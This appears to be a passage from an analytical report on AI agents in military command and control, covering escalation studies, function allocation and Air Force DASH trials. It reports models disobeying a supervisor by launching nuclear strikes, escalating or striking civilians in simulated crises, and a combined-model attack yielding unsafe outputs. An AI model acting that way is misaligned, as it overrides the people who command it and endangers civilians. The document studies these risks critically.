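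In a human staff, the logistics officer would probably hear the crossing time at a meeting and object that the fuel couldn't be there by then. This check is as easy to lose as the informal veto in the division example. McDowell and colleagues propose that many staff habits that look inefficient, such as repeating information, presenting it in several forms and restating each other's ideas, build the understanding and trust that keep a force working together. They add that attempts to introduce advanced technology often replace these habits. If they're right, a headquarters that wants to save an hour by cancelling a coordination meeting should first list the problems people have caught there.

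Errors can also seem more certain as agents pass them on. One subagent's guess that a bridge can carry tanks may appear as fact in the next agent's summary, and then as an unquestioned assumption in the commander's plan. Richard and colleagues report that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attacker, so it gives no error rate for staff planning, but it shows that a combination of models can fail a test that each model passes alone.

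Two staffs who give the same system the same problem may receive different plans, even if neither has made a mistake. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and ran every resulting prompt five times on each of eight models. On prompts about how far to escalate in a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

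They shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows randomness, so a headquarters that did neither could probably get more consistent answers. It shouldn't count on identical ones, since Richard and colleagues cite evidence that outputs vary even at settings users expect to be deterministic. If two neighbouring brigades need compatible plans, it would be safer for one to run the tool and share the result.

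A division normally reviews its brigades' plans and may catch what they missed, but this check can be weaker when both levels use the same AI model. Suppose each level misses 10 per cent of the bad plans it sees. If the misses are independent, 1 per cent of bad plans get past both levels. If both levels use the same model and it overlooks the same flaws each time, 10 per cent get past both, so the second check catches no more bad plans and creates false confidence. Variation between runs gives little protection, because a model can change its recommendation while repeating the same wrong assumption about the enemy.

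Buying models from different suppliers helps, but how much depends on the question. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six companies' models with groups of MBA students in four crisis simulations. Agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 with the students included, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the models agreed only slightly more with one another than with people. Two models may agree because they're both right, so a planner would have to compare their mistakes on the function in question.

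**Partners with different rules.** In a coalition, each country has its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of approval. In Richard and colleagues' coalition scenario, each country's system sends summaries in ordinary language to a shared agent, which combines them. This improves shared awareness but makes the quality of the information harder to verify. For example, one country's system might report a bridge as an available target, meaning that its own country's rules permit the strike. If the shared agent drops that qualification and assigns the bridge to aircraft from a country whose rules forbid the strike, the plan breaks those rules even though both national systems worked correctly. When a new partner's system joins, it also changes who communicates with whom, possibly without approval from any national authority.

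### Language models in simulated crises

An opponent can also react to what a command does. Researchers have studied this mostly by having language models make decisions for countries in simulated crises. In the best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, one model at a time controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are long out of date, and researchers have since studied what makes escalation more or less likely.

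The wording of a model's instructions strongly affects how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the 2024 experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ten simulations for each change. They scored a peace initiative at −2 points and a nuclear attack at 60. Nearly eliminating randomness cut the average score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Keeping the usual randomness but asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions.

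Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one small model, especially as they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a country that never defended itself would score very well. If fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, whoever writes them has part of the commander's authority over risk. Jensen and colleagues found that wording had smaller effects. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats or use in three of eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Which country the model advised mattered more, with an average rate of 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

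Models also tend to tolerate more civilian casualties as a simulation continues. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. A score for the models' tolerance of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. All three models chose some civilian targets, but LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so the choice of model affects how much legal and moral risk a force accepts.

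In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, the students as well as the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The models' agreement with the students fell from between 25 and 54 per cent to between 16 and 33 per cent, probably in part because one of the four simulations, about a wildfire, had no second round, and it was the one in which they agreed most. Students are a weak stand-in for experienced officers, but most of the other studies have no human comparison, so they can't show whether a model would escalate more than the staff it replaced.

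In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

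No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. The rules may explain some of this, since every game ended with a winner.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may account for part of the difference. Even so, a headquarters that tests a model only in open-ended exercises could get a very misleading idea of how it will behave under a deadline.

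These figures are much higher than those of Jensen and colleagues, who found that every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers (threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent). Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while they counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest of the gap, which is most of it, probably arises because each side responds to the other's last move. Single questions therefore seem a poor guide to how a model will behave over a whole campaign.

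A model's restraint in one kind of decision doesn't predict its restraint in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, yet it declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models in simulated settings. In that study, enhanced reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour, and models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes.

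Nearly all of these models played or advised national leaders. An agent that reassigns maintenance units has no nuclear options, and its route to escalation is less direct. It might move fuel and bridging equipment to the front for efficiency, and the enemy might mistake this for preparation to attack. None of the experiments tested this case. A planner could easily test it by showing an exercise opponent only the movements the agent orders and asking what they appear to mean.

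### Delegation at machine speed

*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) makes the boldest case for wide delegation. It predicts that AI will entirely control military operations after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any force that insists on keeping people in or on the loop will lose. The prediction assumes that developers first build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. Commanders would still have to set the intent that the machines carried out, and Lacey thinks officers will need a deeper understanding of war as a result. As evidence of the trend, Lacey says that the Maven system made targeting five times faster, that adding the language model Claude made it another ten times faster, and that this speed made possible more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. These figures show that targeting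 has sped up, but not that removing people from the remaining decisions would win a war.

Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, argues the opposite. Faster targeting leaves people less time to verify what they see, which makes accidental escalation more likely in an ambiguous crisis. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when software shapes each recommendation and several networked units act on it. The institute questions whether the speed is always necessary, and quotes the scholar Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind". Its evidence is mostly reports from current wars, such as reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. It does not measure how much the risk of escalation rises when decisions are faster.

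Much of this disagreement depends on how much of the cycle the person takes up. In the 43-minute example, removing the commander's approval saves 8 minutes, or 19 per cent, because most of the remaining time goes on collecting information, interpreting it and sending orders. That is a small gain for giving up the commander's decision. If a ship has 30 seconds to stop a missile and the operator's approval takes 15 of them, removing it frees half the available time. The ship is also defending itself against something already in flight, so the situation is harder to misread. The case for delegation is much stronger for the ship than for a decision to move forces towards a border, where an hour's delay may do little harm and a mistake could start a war.

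Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, takes a middle position. People would stay in the loop for decisions that risk escalation and move onto the loop where tempo matters most, and authority would shift between the two as conditions changed. This fits the two examples better than a single rule for every decision would. But Annett does not test it, and it works only if someone recognises in time that the risk of escalation has risen. By then, the commander may be relying on a picture the agents have put together.

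## Choosing which functions go to people, machines or both

A ship under missile attack and a force near a tense border need different divisions of labour between people and machines, so a planner has to assign each function separately. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, call this function allocation. They have worked on it since 1951 and still disagree about how to do it.

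### Lists and levels

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that compared people and machines on 11 abilities. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. People appeared to be better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.

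A planner who takes Fitts's list literally gives each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In the division from the earlier example, the agent would compare hundreds of status reports with the list of shortages, and an officer would judge whether the main effort can spare the unit that screens it. Many headquarters would probably split the work the same way without having heard of Fitts.

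Fitts's group, more cautious than many of its later readers, compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Learned models now perceive patterns and reason inductively, which the group listed as human strengths. The machines' listed advantage in repetitive work is now less certain, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, as Jensen and colleagues' benchmark showed.

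De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They think it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine performs it better. But they also write that such a theory explains allocations and is not meant to guide engineering decisions, so their defence doesn't help a planner much even if it is correct.

The list also leaves out arrangements in which a person and a machine share a function. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, filled that gap while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, paraphrased here from the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made standard:

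1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
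9. The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The division's agent officially works at level 5, because its account sends a tasking order once the duty officer approves. The account's permissions would allow level 7 or higher. The scale is useful for describing such gaps between an agent's official level and the level its permissions allow.

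Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation levels is a poor measure of how much authority has moved. Even at level 3, software that cuts thirty options to three may determine the outcome before the commander sees anything. A level 6 system may determine less if its operator is well informed and has time to use the veto. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. He and Verplank never intended it as guidance for design.

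### The dispute over substitution

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a calculation of who does what will miss its main effects. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They reject the idea, which both the list and the scale can suggest, that a machine takes over a piece of work and leaves the rest as it was.

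Suppose the division's logistics officer spends an hour each morning comparing reports, and in doing so learns which maintenance company is exhausted and which brigade always overstates its shortages. If the agent takes over the comparison, the officer still judges the proposed moves, but after a few months no longer has that knowledge. The planner intended to remove an hour of clerical work, but the change also made the officer's judgement worse.

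*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) compares the promised benefits of automation with what people experienced. Designers expected automation to free people from work and reduce how much they needed to know. Instead, it created new kinds of mental work, often at the wrong times, and people needed different knowledge and sometimes lacked the context to decide. The paper also cites the "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to work faster or do more. If this holds for the division, more reassignments will soon fill the logistics officer's free hour.

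Their more specific criticism of levels is that a single scale can't represent both a machine's freedom to act and its ability to look after itself, because a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their controllers let them, because a mistake would have been expensive. The division's agent has the opposite problem if it can issue orders but can't reliably tell when a unit matters to the main effort.

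Bradshaw and colleagues were responding partly to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In 2012 a task force of the board recommended that the Pentagon abandon its debate over levels of autonomy. The task force complained that readers of Sheridan's scale often took it to mean that a vehicle operates at one level, or that the levels were steps in a development plan. In practice a mission involves many functions at once. Each can be allocated differently, and the allocation can change during the mission.

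David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had developed their own scale, replied in 2018. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military AI by the main US scientific advisory body, summarises their case in four points. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning. They offer a systematic way to work out how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance. They can change over time, contrary to the charge that they are fixed. And designers have to decide how much of each function to automate even if they don't use the term "level".

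Experiments can check the second of these claims. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improves results while all is well but makes people more dependent on it, so results may be worse when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. They analysed those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, looking for correlations between the degree of automation and various measures of performance, workload and awareness. Twelve of the 15 correlations were zero. More automation went with worse routine performance in one experiment and better performance in another. Among the nuclear operators it went with better situation awareness, the opposite of what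 the theory predicts.

Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the method ranked results by statistical significance, and a small experiment could easily produce a zero even if automation had a real effect. Still, predicting how a headquarters staff will react to level 5 rather than level 4 requires evidence from skilled people doing complex work, and there is very little of it. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepts that the experiments conflict but considers levels convenient and the best researchers have to offer. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) calls for more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will fix a faulty concept. They mention several airlines that wrote strict levels into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots switch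 the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off independently.

The critics seem right about prediction and roadmaps. A statement such as "the headquarters will reach level 7 by 2028" means almost nothing, because the headquarters performs dozens of functions. Levels remain useful for describing one function at a time, and none of the objections from Bradshaw and the Defense Science Board undermines that use. The two camps also disagree less about substitution than the tone of the debate suggests, since Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves wrote that automation changes human activity and can impose new coordination demands.

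A military order has to name the person who may approve a move, however well people and machines cooperate. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together", but they go too far if they mean that designers should stop asking who does what. Their argument does rule out choosing that person just by comparing a list of what people do well with a list of what machines do well.

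### Working out who can support whom

Later methods start from the dependencies between people and machines. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, distinguish taskwork, which achieves the team's goals, from teamwork, which coordinates the members. Each way of dividing the taskwork creates its own need for teamwork. They require that every member be able to perform each of its assigned functions individually and all of them together, including teamwork.

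An allocation can easily give a person or machine functions it can perform individually but not all together. Suppose a duty officer needs five minutes to review each proposal from an agent. If the agent sends 12 an hour, reviewing them takes the full hour and leaves the officer no time to answer the radio or brief the commander, which are also part of the job. Feigh and Pritchett add that many important attributes of an allocation appear only in detailed simulation or real operations, so a planner should run a full shift in an exercise before relying on such calculations.

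Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed a more detailed method, interdependence analysis. The planner breaks a function into the capacities it requires and rates the main performer on each one: can do it alone, can do it but not fully reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it. The planner then rates what every other team member could add, from making the work more efficient or more reliable to giving help that the performer can't do without. With invented ratings, the table for the division might look like this:

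| Capacity required | Agent as performer | Duty officer as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Track every unit's position and condition | Can do it, but not fully reliably, since some reports arrive late | Can improve reliability by calling a unit |
| Find units that could take over a task | Can do it alone | Cannot help in the time available |
| Recognise that a move would expose the main effort | Can contribute, but needs help | Must help |
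| Send the order | Can do it alone | Can improve reliability by checking the order first |

The third row creates a design requirement. If the officer must help to recognise a dangerous move, the screen has to show which version of the plan the agent used and when the main effort is due to leave. Bradshaw and colleagues, who include Johnson, insist more generally that team members must be able to observe, understand and predict one another. The second row shows a weakness that a list of abilities would have hidden. The agent is best at finding replacements, but nobody can back it up if it stops working at a busy moment. The planner would then fill in a second table with the staff as performers and the agent as supporter, and might find that this arrangement is slower but doesn't have that weakness.

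Roth and colleagues (2019) put this kind of analysis into a larger sequence of four steps. According to the National Academies, they argue that designers need methods to support each one. Applied to the division, the steps are:

1. Analyse the demands of the work. How many reassignments does the division make on a quiet day, and how many during an attack?
2. Explore different ways to distribute it. The agent might propose moves, or check moves that the staff propose.
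3. Examine who depends on whom in both routine and unexpected conditions, such as a failed link to a brigade.
4. Compare the alternatives and the trade-offs between them.

The third step in this sequence improves most on Fitts's list, because an allocation that works well on a normal day may depend on a phone line that the enemy will cut first.

Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, a company that wants to build a nuclear plant identifies the functions that keep the plant safe, assigns them to people, machines or both, and submits its analysis to the commission for review. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, who work for the commission, write in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025) that any allocation should begin by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. It is rarely both, so people and machines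 end up dividing most of the work.

Complete automation clearly isn't mandatory for the division's maintenance units, since nothing terrible happens if a move waits half an hour. It might be for the ship with 30 seconds to stop a missile. Asking first whether complete automation is mandatory keeps a headquarters from automating a function merely because it can.

Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The reactor should shut down automatically, and an operator shuts it down if it doesn't. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, water circulates through the core by natural convection and cools it without a person or a computer. The plant's designers have thus assigned a backup for the most urgent function and made another function almost independent of anyone's competence. A headquarters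 can do something similar by leaving the screening units out of the pool that the agent may draw from.

The commission published the current version of the nuclear guidance in 2012, but its main technical basis for function allocation dates from 1983. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 later sources to see whether it needed updating. Only about a quarter used quantitative methods. Most recommended a middle level of automation, roughly levels 5 and 6, and nearly all those that dealt with keeping people in the loop favoured leaving the decisions to people. Dickerson and colleagues trace this consensus partly to the belief that people have better judgement, which also appears in Fitts's list. Leaving dangerous decisions to people is a reasonable default, but widespread agreement based on that belief doesn't show that the belief holds for a current model.

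### Three allocations for the same function

The fourth of Roth's steps is easier to follow with numbers. All the figures below are invented. The division is choosing between three arrangements for reassigning units: the staff does it alone, the agent does it alone, or the agent proposes and an officer reviews. The cost of an arrangement, in minutes per decision, is

time spent deciding + (error rate × cost of an error) + time spent coordinating.

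The staff needs 15 minutes to decide on each move and gets 3 per cent of moves wrong. The agent needs none of the staff's time and gets 5 per cent wrong. In the joint arrangement, an officer reviews each of the agent's proposals for five minutes and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones, which leaves an error rate of 5 × 0.2 = 1 per cent. A bad move of a maintenance unit wastes five hours, or 300 minutes.

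| | Staff alone | Agent alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected cost of errors | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| **Total without coordination** | **24** | **15** | **8** |
| Time spent coordinating | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total with coordination** | **29** | **20** | **23** |

Without coordination, the joint arrangement wins easily. Once the planner counts coordination, the agent alone is slightly cheaper.

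The joint arrangement needs more coordination because the officer and the agent have to work with each other as well as with the brigades. Someone must tell the agent when the plan changes, check how old its data is, find out why it chose a particular unit, and decide what happens when the officer disagrees. These jobs are easy to forget because nobody had to do them before. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources. Its six categories include sharing information, control and coordination, decision support, and monitoring the team's performance. A planner could use them as a checklist when estimating that 15 minutes.

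The estimate also depends on the number of decisions. If coordination is mostly a matter of keeping the agent's picture of the plan up to date, it may take two hours a day however many moves the agent proposes. That is 15 minutes per move if there are eight moves a day, but only three if there are 40. With 40 moves, the joint arrangement again takes the least time per move, 11 minutes, but the officer has to spend 200 minutes a day on reviews.

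For the unit screening the main effort, an error could kill people, and any conversion of that harm into minutes would be arbitrary. The planner can still choose between the staff and the joint arrangement without one. Both take 20 minutes of people's time, including coordination, so the better one is the one that makes fewer errors. The staff errs in 3 per cent of cases. If the officer catches a share *c* of the agent's bad proposals, the joint error rate is 5 × (1 − *c*) per cent, which is below 3 per cent only if *c* is greater than 0.4. At the assumed 80 per cent, the joint arrangement is much safer, with an error rate of 1 per cent. If the officer is tired and catches only 20 per cent, the rate is 4 per cent, and the division would have done better without the agent.

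Experiments give some reason to doubt that combining people and machines automatically improves performance. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people controlled a changing simulated task with different amounts of automation. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone. The computer was far simpler than a current agent, so planners can infer little from the size of the effect today, but people would still have the extra work of comparing two sets of options. The National Academies conclude that a human-AI team will outperform its members only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time.

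The table also doesn't show that choosing one column changes the figures in the others, which is Dekker and Woods's objection. The staff's 3 per cent error rate comes from people who reassign units every day. After a year in which the agent has done it, the same people might get 8 per cent wrong, and nobody would find out until the agent failed and they had to take over. A planner can allow for this by estimating each column twice, for the first month and for the end of the first year, and by including the time the staff would need to stay in practice.

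### What the planner must know about the machine

All of these methods need facts about both the people and the machine. For decades, the facts about people were harder to get. Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price, a researcher who wrote in 1985 that function allocation relied on large quantities of data about human performance, and that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Facts about the machine were supposed to be easy to get, since engineers had specified what it would do. When the machine is a learned model, its behavior is uncertain too.

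*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI agents from earlier software, including earlier machine learning. Earlier software did bounded tasks, failed in ways that engineers could characterise, and followed the same decision policy until someone deliberately changed it. With an agent, people are uncertain what steps it will take, whether its outputs have a sound basis, and whether it will have the same objectives, limits and abilities next time. The table shows where these differences affect the division's choice.

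| What the planner needs to know | Where it enters | Can the planner find out for a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and price | Cost of each arrangement | Yes, by measuring them |
| What its account can do | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale | Yes, from the permissions |
| Which functions it can perform | Fitts's list; Feigh and Pritchett's requirements | Partly, from tests on a sample of cases |
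| How often it errs in this division | Three-way comparison | Partly, if the test cases resemble the division's own |
| Which cases it will get wrong | Interdependence analysis | Poorly, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one |
| What it will do next | Time spent coordinating | Poorly, because an agent revises its steps as it works |
| Whether it will behave the same next month | Every method | No, because updates, memory and new tools can all change it |

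The fifth row is probably the most serious problem for interdependence analysis, which puts a person's help where the machine is weak. With the rule-based transponder alarm, the planner knows in advance which cases a person must check. But the planner may know that 5 per cent of the agent's proposals are bad without knowing what the bad ones have in common. The officer then has to review every proposal with equal care, which is the most demanding form of support and the hardest to keep up.

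Feigh and Pritchett's requirement that a team member be able to perform its whole set of functions is also harder to apply to an AI agent than to a simple machine such as a calculator. An agent that tracks units well and proposes moves well in separate tests may do worse when it does both for a week, because its early mistakes carry over. The planner therefore needs test results for the whole job and should be suspicious of any allocation based on separate scores.

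A planner who lacks a reliable error rate for the agent can still calculate the rate at which the choice would change. If *p* is the agent's error rate, moving a maintenance unit takes 5 + 300*p* minutes with the agent alone. In the joint arrangement, where the officer catches 80 per cent of the errors, it takes 20 + 60*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 6.25 per cent. The assumed rate was 5 per cent, so the case for letting the agent work alone depends on a margin of 1.25 percentage points, and an update could raise the error rate by that much without anyone in the division noticing. To choose between the two arrangements, the division need only know whether the agent's error rate on this function, in the division's own conditions, is below about 6 per cent.

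## Measuring whether a learned model can do the job

Letting its agent move maintenance units without review makes sense for the division only if the agent gets fewer than about 6 per cent of those moves wrong. The supplier's specification can't provide the agent's error rate, so the division has to test the agent. It needs to measure how well the staff and the agent each perform the same function alone, and how well they perform it together.

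Leaving out a test of the staff alone, the agent alone or the two together can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. Suppose that on some planning task the staff alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the agent alone 95 per cent, and an officer who reviews the agent's proposals 90 per cent. A headquarters that compared only the staff alone with the reviewing officer would see a gain of ten points, but wouldn't notice that the officer's review made the agent's results five points worse.

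A reviewer can add errors by rejecting good proposals. The earlier comparison of three arrangements assumed that the officer catches 80 per cent of the agent's bad proposals and leaves every good one alone. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad, the officer catches 40 and 10 get through. But if the officer also replaces 5 per cent of the 950 good proposals with worse moves, that adds about 48 errors, for a total of about 58, compared with the 50 the agent would have made by itself.

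All three tests should use equally hard problems, the same data, the same time limit and the same interruptions. Half the crews should start with the tool, because if every crew worked alone first, the effect of practice would look like an effect of the tool. The experts who grade the answers shouldn't know which came from software.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most relevant public tests are probably the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, because military professionals took part and worked on specific C2 functions. In each two-week event, programmers from several companies and the Air Force build tools for functions in the Transformational Model. Battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle.

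DASH 1, in April 2025, covered "perceive actionable entity". US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, reports that decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone. Its errors were "on par with human error". The run without the new software always came first, so practice may explain some of the speed-up. The figures also mix two of the three tests, since the decision time measures people and software together, while the error rate measures the software's own answers.

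DASH 2 followed in July 2025 and covered "match effectors", here limited to matching weapon systems to a target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Colonel Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, gave the validity figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The software's error rates were again similar to people's. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

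The higher figure is an estimate of what a repair would have achieved. At the lower figure, a list of 6,000 solutions would contain 1,800 invalid ones. The tools ranked their solutions, so a crew would mostly look at the top of the list. The most useful figure would therefore be the share of top-ranked solutions that were valid, which the Air Force hasn't published.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the same team, was more cautious two months later. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude recalled that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes. But the software's plans, Claude said, "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said the software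 might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Two weeks had been too short to build in all the checks.

Claude's remarks are compatible with Ohlund's, because people also produce many unworkable plans. The type of error still matters, because a tired officer would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission but might approve the infrared weapon without thinking about the clouds.

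How much faster the software was than people in DASH 2 depends on what is counted. Ohlund called it 16 times faster. By Claude's figures, it was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans, and Breaking Defense calculated that it was 400 times faster per plan. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the plans. If checking takes one minute per plan, a crew needs just over ten minutes to produce and check ten plans with the software, compared with 16 minutes to write three by hand. The crew is then only about 1.6 times faster with the software, not counting any time it spends checking the plans it writes by hand.

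In DASH 3, in September 2025, people and software tools generated battle courses of action, such as plans for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

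Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The details match DASH 2, so the two experiments appear to belong to the same series, held a couple of months apart and covering different functions.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense there were many reasons to be careful with the comparison. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, spanning air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews normally work with classified networks and data, but the experiment used unclassified stand-ins so that companies and allies could take part. An experienced joint crew on its own equipment would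 probably have done better than 48 per cent.

However, the scenario was also new to the software tools. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables of weapon performance. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best tools did not. People in war also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so some of the tools' advantage would probably carry over to war.

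The 97 per cent figure depended on preparation. The company behind the best tool had put all the briefing data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. A headquarters at war gets late, incomplete and contradictory reports, and may have nobody free to tidy them. The planner should either test the tool on untidy data or count the hours of preparation as part of the work the tool requires.

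The figure is also the best of six companies' results. If six tools were each right 80 per cent of the time and graders scored each one on 20 independent problems, the highest score would average about 91 per cent by luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap in DASH 3, because the highest score among six tools that were each right 48 per cent of the time would average only about 62 per cent. The best result is still relevant because a headquarters would naturally buy the best tool, but the headquarters should test that tool again on new problems and expect a somewhat lower score.

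DASH 3 barely tested weather, which had been the weak point in Claude's example, because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Organisers instead announced events such as airfield closures manually. Ohlund added that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force linked these three functions in May 2026, in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Different companies had written the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed each tool's output to the next. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could do five or six in that time with the tools.

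That is one participant's impression after a week of practice. The data analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared. The battle managers also spent the two weeks telling developers what to fix, which is a good way to build software but means they aren't independent judges of it.

Another DASH took place in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software measured the crews' runs with and without the companies' tools and showed the results immediately, but it gives no accuracy figures.

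| Experiment | Accuracy of people alone | Accuracy of software alone | Accuracy of people with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No figure | Similar to people's | No figure |
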